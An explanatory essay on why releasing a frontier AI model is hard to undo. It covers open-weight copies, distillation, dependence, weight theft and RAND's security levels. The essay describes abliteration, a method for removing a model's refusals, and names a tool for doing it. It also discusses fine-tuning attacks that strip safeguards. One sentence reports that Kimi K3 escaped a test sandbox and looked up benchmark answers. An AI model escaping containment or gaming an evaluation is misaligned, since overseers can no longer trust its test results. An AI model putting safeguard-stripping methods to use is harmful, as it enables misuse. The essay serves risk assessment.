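# What makes the release of a frontier AI model hard to undo

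## What undoing a release would involve

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, like those behind chat assistants and coding agents, whose abilities are close to those of the best models built so far. Developers release such models to the public or to paying customers, and sometimes want to withdraw one. Testers may have missed a dangerous ability, criminals may have found a use for the model, or it may behave badly. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for handling AI incidents, cites two early cases. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, because it produced made-up content. Switching those models off was easy, but how much a withdrawal achieves depends on what the release has already left behind, which depends first on what the developer handed out.

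A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the model consists mainly of a very large set of these numbers. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the network gives useful answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

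Running a model, which means passing requests through its finished weights, is far cheaper than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few, and that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. For DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, priced the necessary chips at $256,000, not including servers. So anyone who gets a copy of the weights has the model without having paid to train it. They can also change the model by training it further, compressing it or merging its weights with another model's. A model made from released weights in this way is called a derivative.

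Releases take three main forms. With API access, also called hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users' software sends requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). With open weights, anyone may download the weights, but most developers who publish them keep the training data and code private, so these releases are less open than "open source" usually implies. In a staged release, the developer expands access in steps, by user group or by model size, and can stop between steps.

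The Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in the summer of 2026. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German trade report, dates the announcement to 14 August. Z.AI held back the weights at first because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI co-wrote, vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and the API followed, and the weights came last. The weights appeared on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, on 28 August. Z.AI could have stopped the release until that day, but afterwards it could end only its own service. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public.

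### Withdrawal, recall and restoration

*Reversible experiments putting geological disposal to the test*, a paper on burying nuclear waste, sets two conditions for calling a technology reversible: people must be able to stop its further development and use, and to undo its undesirable consequences. With software, shutting down the original service is also different from removing every copy, because copies can outlive the service.

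Withdrawal means the developer stops offering the model. Recall means retrieving or deleting the copies that others hold. Restoration means returning the world to its state before the release.

Suppose a company named Alder publishes the weights of a coding model and also serves the model through its own API. Five weeks later, its staff discover that the model can write working attacks on the software that controls water pumps. Alder withdraws the API, and within five minutes no request gets an answer. It also tries to recall the weights by asking the hosting site to take down the files, which the site does within the hour. The recall fails because 30,000 people have already downloaded the files, Alder has no list of their names, and some of them have posted copies elsewhere.

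Suppose every copy of the model vanished overnight. A competitor would still have the model it trained on answers collected through the API. Two other laboratories would still have staff working on the same problem, because they had seen that someone could solve it. A small utility whose maintenance scripts called the model would spend the next morning doing the work by hand. Restoration would also fail, even if Alder had never published the weights, because none of these effects required anyone to download them.

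A recall could also succeed without anyone being able to prove it. If a developer shares weights with a limited group, Barnett allows that authorities might step in before the weights spread, but checking that nobody had made another copy would be extremely hard. Ordinary training already puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions.

### Three grades of reversibility

Reversibility comes in degrees. In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) places it on a scale that ends in absolute irreversibility. He uses three variables to determine a position on the scale: how long the impacts last, how much it costs to revoke them, and how far something else can replace what was lost. For AI models, the last variable is often decisive. A firm that loses a model may not need it back if it can find a substitute that is good enough for the same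 task.

Three grades are enough for judging a release:

- An effect is *reversible* if the developer can remove it alone, soon, and at a cost it would readily accept. Access through an API with few users is an example.
- An effect is *reversible at a high cost* if a way back exists but somebody must pay heavily for it in money, time or lost service. A hospital network that had built a model into its records system could replace it, perhaps after a year's work.
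- An effect is *practically impossible to reverse* if nobody knows a method that would work at a price anyone would pay. Weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded are in this position.

These grades apply to single effects. Alder's release had effects of all three kinds, so a single grade for the whole release would leave out most of what a decision-maker needs to know.

Barnett's paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the closest thing to a published grading. It grades fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development.

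| Grade | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling (getting more from a model by running it longer); development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of catastrophically dangerous models; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult | Inability to track existing hardware; inability to track new hardware production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; societal dependence and public support; geopolitical changes |
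| Reversible | Subversion of hardware monitoring; AI company influence; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

"Catastrophically dangerous" models here include those that could directly cause large-scale harm, those that could substantially help to build such a model, and those that someone could modify to do either.

The grades are one author's judgements, and Barnett gives no measurements of cost or time to support them. They concern governments, so they apply only partly to a developer's decision. The grade for releasing a dangerous model applies well, because neither a company nor a state can gather up the copies. The "difficult" grade for dependence is a weaker guide, because Barnett has in mind an economy, a military and a public that have all come to rely on AI and may resist any restraint. Switching off one model could be much easier than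 that if three good substitutes are on sale, but it could be harder than the label suggests if there are none.

Training a dangerous model, even without releasing it, is another entry that counts as almost impossible to reverse, because a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A company that only wants to end its own service does not have to prove this.

### What a host can do, and what it loses

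A developer that hosts its model has many responses short of turning it off. O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions on users, on how often they may call the model, on its features and on permitted uses, with shutdown as the last resort. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give a similar list and point out that the developer loses every item on it for each copy that someone downloads. The main levers are these:

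- Monitoring. The host can look through requests and answers for signs of abuse. It sees nothing of what a downloaded copy does.
- Rate limits. The host can cap requests per hour or per user, which slows the harm while staff investigate. A downloaded copy runs as fast as its holder's chips allow.
- Account bans. The host can block one person, or block everybody except an approved list. A downloaded copy needs no account.
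- Updates. The host can filter outputs, retrain the model or remove a feature, and every user gets the change. People running their own copies can ignore the new version, and they can also strip the safeguards from the old one.
- Shutdown. The host can take the model off the market, cut the power to its servers or delete the weights. Only the holder of a downloaded copy can do that to the copy.

The options in the middle of the list matter because they allow a partial withdrawal. In one invented scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and users build autonomous agents that turn out to serve a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy. This fixes the problem without cutting off the customers who would be harmed most. With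 open weights, the same company could ask hosting sites to remove the files and could publish a safer version, but neither step would work unless people cooperated.

Hosting a model does not guarantee control over it. Tse and colleagues concede that a host sees little of what customers do with a model, and that customers who can fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) can override its safeguards. All five levers also act only on future use, so they do not affect answers the model has already given.

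### The five routes, in order

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws its critical boundary at the moment weights become public. That is the sharpest line in the subject, though a model can leave lasting effects without ever crossing it. A route, in what follows, is one of the ways in which a release leaves something behind after withdrawal. There are five, and an assessor can check them in this order:

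1. Published weights: people who downloaded the model keep it, together with any derivatives.
2. Stolen weights: an intruder or an insider may have copied weights that the developer meant to keep private.
3. Training on outputs: another developer may have used the model's answers to train its own, a method called distillation.
4. Demonstration to rivals: the release shows that a capability is feasible, so rivals pursue it sooner or harder, which is the demonstration effect.
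5. Dependence: users, firms or public services may have come to rely on the model, so that switching it off imposes a cost on them.

The first question is whether the weights are public, because if they are, recall is already practically impossible, and it hardly matters whether someone also stole them or imitated the model from its answers. If the weights are private, the next question is whether they were stolen, because a thief gets nearly everything that publication would have given and the developer may not know about the theft. Distillation comes third because it yields an imitation of the model, and demonstration comes last because it yields only the knowledge that what the model does is possible.

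Dependence comes last because it concerns a different issue, the harm that withdrawing the model would itself cause. An assessor who finds that the weights are public should still check demonstration and dependence, because neither can be inferred from the weights being public.

### Why the time since release matters

Delay makes a release harder to undo on every route, though at different speeds. People keep downloading published weights and making derivatives, so a takedown after an hour may catch most copies, while one after a month may catch very few. Hosted weights can be stolen as long as they are on a server, even after a withdrawal if the developer keeps them there. A competitor collecting the model's answers has more of them each week.

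The fastest effect of a release is to show rivals, on the first day, that such a model is possible. Solaiman and colleagues described competitive pressure from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025.

People take time to become dependent on a model. Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues note that users did not yet depend significantly on either. They expect dependence to grow as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive purposes, and they worry that companies will then become less willing to withdraw it.

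It is often hard to say when an effect became irreversible. Publication happens on a known date, but perhaps only the thief knows when a theft took place, and dependence develops without a specific date. Barnett finds the same problem at the level of governments, where there are no clear points of no return and people may recognise a threshold only after passing it.

The benefit of withdrawing a model shrinks as other models catch up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this with a constant acquisition rate λ, the chance per year that a given actor obtains an adequate substitute. The average wait is then 1/λ years. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task, since a model that can find software flaws may be unable to carry out an intrusion.

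Commey assumes λ = 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years for a substitute, and λ = 0.70 for ordinary defenders, an average of about 1.43 years. Both figures are assumptions chosen to run the mathematical model. If the first is right, a sophisticated adversary has roughly a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute one year after release (1 − e<sup>−0.95</sup>). An adversary with a substitute would lose nothing they still needed if the released model were withdrawn at that point, but any defender still without one would lose the model.

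## Published weights: counting the copies that cannot be recalled

Published weights cannot be recalled once an outsider has downloaded them. An assessor still has to track the copies, because how many there are, where they are and who has altered them determine how much a takedown or a fix can do. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is a useful release to track. Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gave the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and ranked it behind only the strongest closed models. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face late on 27 July 2026.

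### From one upload to copies nobody can list

Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured the Kimi K3 upload at 96 files totalling 1.56 terabytes. Until an outsider downloads such files, the developer can fully recall them by deleting them. That period was very short for K3. 李 (2026), in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*, a report for a Chinese business daily, writes that nearly 3,700 developers were already waiting half an hour before the upload. A data centre with a 10-gigabit connection can download 1.56 terabytes in about 21 minutes, while a 100-megabit home connection takes about a day and a half.

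After the first download, the developer can only ask people to delete their copies, which is very unlikely to get rid of them all. Suppose 3,700 people have the weights and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of deleting them on request. The chance that all of them do is 0.999<sup>3700</sup>, or about 2.5 per cent, and one remaining copy is enough for the weights to spread again. Real downloaders are less likely to comply. 智东西's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放，海外开发者称其为“本地版Fable 5”* quotes the founder of an AI infrastructure start-up who urged people to download K3 so that nobody could ever take it away from him.

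The next copies to count are mirrors, which people post under other accounts, on other sites or through BitTorrent. A torrent has no central server. Each person who downloads the files also sends pieces of them to others, so the developer has no single operator to ask to remove them.

People also compress the weights. A model with 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 terabytes at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, but takes up 1.4 terabytes at four bits. The real files are a little larger because some parts need more precision. Moonshot compressed the weights itself. When a developer publishes only the larger format, volunteers usually make smaller versions, which run on cheaper machines with some loss of quality.

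Compressing a model, training it further or merging it with another changes its files, which makes enforcement harder. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight changes the code. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes better tracing methods, which study a model's "heritage" or hide a watermark in its weights. The institute thinks people can get round these methods with some effort, and that the main obstacle is persuading distribution platforms to adopt them.

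Finally, cloud companies load the weights onto their own servers and sell access. For K3 this also started on the first day, when Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced they were ready to run it. Featherless, another host, offers K3 through its own API and advertises that it keeps no logs of what users send. Its customers need no chips of their own, and Moonshot can't see what they do. But these hosts are the easiest holders of the weights to reach after a release, because they have names, addresses and paying customers. A developer that wants to limit the damage should therefore write to them first.

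Copies of published weights are hard to count. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gets over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. That figure doesn't give the number of holders, because one company's servers may fetch the same files every time they restart, while someone who downloads once may pass on copies that no site counts. The early numbers for K3, such as the queue of developers and the 4,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first half hour, reflect interest in the model more than how widely it has spread. The exact count hardly matters for a release decision. A developer should assume that the number of holders is unknown and that some of them will never cooperate.

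### Three attempts to take weights back

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. This leak had the same result as publication. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the files or scripts for fetching them, but the torrent kept working. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran a compressed version of the smallest model on an ordinary laptop. Within a month of the announcement, people had mirrored and compressed the weights and made derivatives of them, and anyone who knew about the torrent could bypass Meta's approval process.

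WizardLM-2 is a cleaner test because Microsoft published it deliberately and then tried to withdraw it. Its researchers released the model on 15 April 2024 and took the weights down within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten to test it for toxic output, a step the company required before release. Even this quick withdrawal came too late, because users already had copies under a licence that allowed redistribution. Users put the weights back on Hugging Face under other accounts and made compressed versions, and cloud companies sold access to the largest model.

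In late August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that generates speech and can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. On 5 September it closed the public code repository, saying that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. It later reopened the repository without the speech-generation code. It also removed the larger of the two models from its Hugging Face page. Users had already copied the code and weights, and they kept them available under a community account and several personal accounts.

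None of the three recalls worked, although Meta and Microsoft acted within weeks at most. The withdrawals only took away the official version, along with its documentation, its updates and the company's name. That might lead a cautious business to drop the model, but it gives someone who wants to clone a stranger's voice no reason to do so.

### What removal from a platform achieves

Hugging Face is where most people look for open models, and a lot of software fetches files from it automatically. vLLM, for example, is a widely used open-source program for running models. Its makers' guide to running K3, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), gives a command that contains the model's Hugging Face address. If the site removed the files, that command would stop working for everyone who didn't already have a copy. They would have to find a mirror, judge whether a stranger's upload was genuine and change their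 settings. Many casual users would give up, so the UK AI Security Institute thinks halting downloads can still slow a model's spread.

Removing a model from a hosting platform delays a determined user by an afternoon, and the platform has to decide again whether to remove each new upload. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the safeguards.

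Abliteration, a method for removing a model's refusals, explains why there are so many copies without safeguards. Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a language model's internal signals controls whether it refuses a request. They ran harmful and harmless requests through a model, averaged the internal signals for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction r that represents refusal. Replacing each weight matrix W that feeds into those signals with W − rr<sup>T</sup>W prevents the model from producing the refusal signal. The method needs no training run. A free tool called Heretic removes safeguards from mainstream models without requiring users to understand the mathematics.

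Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, and in early October Hugging Face took down a version that its creator had labelled as abliterated for offensive cyber work. In November the same creator still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to users who accepted some conditions, and claimed that it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. The creator also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) is dated 5 November and Stokel-Walker's article 11 November, so the unrestricted version appeared within about a week.

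The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and left similar ones up. A consistent rule would be hard to write. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes Heretic, argues that taking out refusals just makes a model answer what people ask, and a security tester may have good reasons for wanting that. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey grants that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between doing that and offering the result to everybody. Removing these models raises the skill an attacker needs, which helps because most would-be attackers have little, but it doesn't recall copies people have already downloaded.

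### Fixes and licences stop at the download

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI cannot roll back.

The same limit applied to K3. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model drew scrutiny in August, a few weeks after the weights came out, because it had escaped from a test sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could apply whatever it learned to the next model, but the K3 copies on other people's servers stayed as they were, since a file of weights has no way to fetch corrections.

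Even a willing user may have trouble applying a fix. Suppose Alder, the company from the earlier example, publishes corrected weights for its coding model. A hospital's supplier runs a compressed copy of a version that a third firm fine-tuned on medical records. The third firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights, someone would have to compress the result, and the supplier would have to test and install it. If any of them has lost interest, the fix won't reach the hospital. Tse and colleagues add that when a large share of applications are built on a few base models, an unresolved flaw in one of those models can cause many failures at once.

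Moonshot AI's licence for K3 gives everyone permission to use, copy, modify, distribute, sublicense and sell the model free of charge, with some commercial conditions. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement before using it commercially, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence has no clause that allows Moonshot to end the permission or demand deletion, so somebody who downloaded K3 in July and complies with the terms would have the right to keep it after a withdrawal.

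A stricter licence would help only a little. Meta's terms for LLaMA allowed research use only, but they did not stop people from downloading the torrent anonymously. A licence gives a developer grounds to act against a named company that values its reputation. Moonshot's separate agreements with large hosts of K3 might give it some leverage, depending on the terms it negotiated. How far the law can compel anyone else is covered under the steps of withdrawal.

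### What has to happen before publication

A developer that can't correct copies later has to settle what the model can do before anyone downloads it. Training a finished model to refuse isn't enough. The UK AI Security Institute reports that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples removes current safeguards of that kind within minutes. Its staff rate two measures among the most important: testing the model with full access to its weights, including after hostile fine-tuning, and filtering the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material.

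Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the second idea in *Deep Ignorance*. (This is a different O'Brien from the one cited earlier for the incident-response plan.) They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read. One model was trained on all the text, while for the others the team first removed text about biology that could help someone build a weapon.

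The filter had two stages. A simple program first looked for suspicious terms, which another language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents. Around 91 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. The rest could go to a small classifier, a model trained to tell dangerous biology from harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the main training set and 9.36 per cent of the smaller set used at the end. Running the filter took less than one per cent of the computing power used for training.

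The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions about virology, genetic engineering and related subjects, as a proxy for real weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original questions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing at random among the four options. So the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a harder version in which the model had to evaluate each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense didn't noticeably fall.

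The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models withstood the full attack, a resistance the team puts at more than ten times that of the best methods applied after training. Even ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those post-training methods, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

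This is the best evidence that a developer can build a lasting defence into published weights, but it has clear limits. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which costs roughly a hundred dollars at current rental prices, and a serious group could spend a thousand times as much. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. Filtering doesn't help when the user supplies the missing facts, and the filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced that weakness, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

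It's also unclear which other dangers filtering suits. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. They single out hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders need such similar knowledge.

Moonshot has since tried it on hacking. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, in order not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin gives the scores on the company's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

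| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. It also left K3.1 Pro scoring below an open model that anyone could already download, which was Moonshot's goal. But the released model still succeeds almost two and a half times as often as K3, and an attacker who fails on one flaw can try another.

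The effect was probably so much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance* because Moonshot AI seems to have filtered only the data it added to an existing model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with a great deal of further training, and K3 had already absorbed whatever its original training data held. General programming skill would explain much of the rest, since finding a flaw in order to fix it is most of the work of exploiting it. Anyone considering this method for a release should ask for the model's score after an attacker has trained it on the missing material, which *Deep Ignorance* reports for biology.

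### Who can run a 1.56-terabyte model

One objection is that people can download a frontier model without being able to use it. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, which are specialised AI chips. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026; roughly, "The main benefit of opening K3 isn't that you get to download it") calculates that a hobbyist would need at least 25 Mac minis just to hold the weights. That assumes the 2024 model with the most memory, and the machines would still pass data to each other far too slowly. When people ran DeepSeek-R1 at home in early 2025, most were really running much smaller models that DeepSeek had released alongside it, but Moonshot published no small versions of K3.

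The objection is partly right. Tse and colleagues accept that at the frontier, hardware costs and the need for expertise concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. Commey includes this in his mathematical model by separating the day an actor gets the weights from the day the actor can use them. If that lag is ℓ and the actor would otherwise find a substitute at time T, effective access begins at the earlier of the two, min(T, ℓ). Hardware requirements lengthen ℓ but don't bring the weights back, so an assessor has to estimate how long ℓ is and whether it is shrinking.

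The recommendation to run K3 on 64 chips is about efficiency. Hyperstack explains that the model serves many users more cheaply when a large group of chips can exchange data quickly. On the day of release, the vLLM team got it running on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or eight comparable ones from AMD. A machine like that is still very expensive to buy, but hardware that can run K3 can be rented. On 28 July Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour on 32 rented H100s, an older chip that the official instructions didn't list as supported. The service was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Eight hours would cost $512, which a criminal gang could easily afford, though a teenager probably couldn't.

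The teenager can buy access from a host like Featherless instead, or wait for costs to fall as chips get cheaper and people improve the software. The vLLM team raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on the same 16 chips by adding a small helper model that drafts several words ahead for K3 to check. They published the helper model too. Smaller imitations and more heavily compressed versions would lower costs further, and neither requires Moonshot's permission.

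Hardware requirements will probably mean that fewer people misuse a model in the first months, but they are a poor reason to publish one that would be dangerous in the hands of anyone with a few hundred dollars.

### Whether old weights stop mattering

The other objection is that published weights become less important over time without any intervention. Few people would choose to run the 2023 LLaMA today. If better models arrive every few months, a bad release might fall out of use. The UK AI Security Institute suggests encouraging this by replacing a withdrawn model with a safer version.

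Ordinary users will move to a better model when one appears, and they will get any fixes that come with it. But the people who cause concern need a model that will do what they ask. If the newest models refuse to write ransomware, or run on servers where someone may notice, their best choice may be an older model with its safeguards stripped out. When a safer replacement comes out, those who stay with the old version will tend to be those who wanted whatever the developer removed.

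Further training can also make old weights more capable. The original K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, and K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further, solved 81 per cent. Moonshot spent heavily on that training, and few others could match it. But K3's weights were public the whole time, so any laboratory or state with enough chips could have started from the same point. Testing a model on release day therefore understates what its weights may be able to do two years later.

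How fast the danger fades depends mostly on whether defenders can change the target. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. That ability loses value as browser makers fix the flaws and people update, although some never do. Nobody can patch the human immune system the way they patch a browser, so instructions for making a pathogen more contagious would be about as useful in ten years as they are now. The same is true of a voice generator good enough to fool a relative. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which doesn't require the latest model.

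## Hosted weights: judging the risk of theft

A developer that keeps its weights on servers it controls can still have them stolen. The thief then has the model without paying to train it and without the host's controls. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that the thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged), but may be able to work that out from the weights.

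An assessor has to infer the risk of theft from where copies of the weights are stored, who can access them, who would want them and how quickly the developer would notice a copy being taken.

### Copies before and after release

Model weights are exposed to theft from training onward, since training spreads copies across many chips. After training, researchers experiment on the model and the company's staff use it for their own work. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops.

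Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed an internal system called Model 2. It was one of many exploratory versions that the company trains and tests without intending to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a model it offered only to invited organisations. Somebody could still steal the weights of a model kept internal, even though the company has no downloads to recall or customers to cut off.

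Release puts copies of a model's weights in more places. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, a public API, and machines that another organisation runs for itself. An unreleased model usually needs only the first three. According to its Risk Report, Anthropic was serving Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft by February 2026. Each of those companies has its own buildings, technicians and administrators, and Anthropic can't supervise those workers as closely as its own staff.

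A released model is also harder to isolate. A laboratory could keep an experimental model on a network with no outside connection, though this would inconvenience its researchers. Customers expect an API to answer at any hour, so the servers that hold the weights have to exchange data with the outside world, even if only through intermediate systems.

A successful launch makes the weights more attractive to thieves, because outsiders can read the test results and try the model themselves instead of guessing how good it is. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of the company's second such report, lists three trends that Anthropic expects to make its weights harder to protect. New data centres come online at providers whose security varies, and models improve faster than defences do. The third trend is that stricter checks on customers and better protection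 against copying a model through its outputs make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. A developer that takes these measures should therefore expect more attempts at theft.

Restricting who may use a model does little to reduce the risk of theft if a public model runs on the same weights. In August Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to everyone and reserving Mythos 5 for invited organisations. The blogger notes that the two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Those programs are separate from the weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

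### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It collected 38 ways of attacking a developer and asked the experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It used their answers to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each named for the strongest class of attacker that a system at that level should stop.

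| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products; a log of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
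| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Stored weights cut off from every outside network; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the requirements of the ones below it. RAND describes the first four as "likely" to stop their attackers, but for SL5 it requires only a plausible claim that the level would stop most of its attackers.

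The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So a claim to have reached SL2 is fairly easy to check against the list, but competent reviewers could disagree about whether a company had reached SL4.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published the first revision of a standard for AI data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026). Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5. Nevo also warns, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If so, the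 same defences may stop a criminal gang this year and fail to stop the same gang next year.

A model's security level is that of its least protected full copy, because the level describes the whole arrangement. Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, keeps its coding model private this time. Its own data centre meets SL3, but a cloud partner that serves the same model in another country meets only SL2. The model is at SL2, and more spending on Alder's own data centre won't raise that level.

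### Where the developers stand in 2026

Most large developers have promised to protect their weights. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies and found measures for securing weights in eleven, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The exception was the policy of the Korean company Naver. These policies mostly describe what a company will do once a model reaches a dangerous ability, so they are poor evidence of how well the company protects its servers today.

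Anthropic has been unusually specific about what it can't stop. It applies a set of safeguards called ASL-3 to its stronger models, and in February 2026 it described their security as designed to protect weights against most attackers outside governments, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put the following attackers out of scope:

- state programmes that specifically target the company;
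- roughly ten other groups with state-level resources or backing, able to develop new kinds of attack;
- sophisticated insiders, by which it means people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

The last exclusion matters because ASL-3 and SL3 are easy to confuse. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 would stop an employee whose job involves the weights. A reader who treated the two as equivalent would overestimate the protection ASL-3 provides.

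The position was much the same in August. According to the blogger's analysis, Anthropic reported that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown software flaws. This is one company's judgement of its competitors, but it fits RAND's view in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

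The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that ASL-3 was no longer enough, because the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. His earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the third version of the company's policy names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the industry and asks for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't say it has reached the level of security it recommends.

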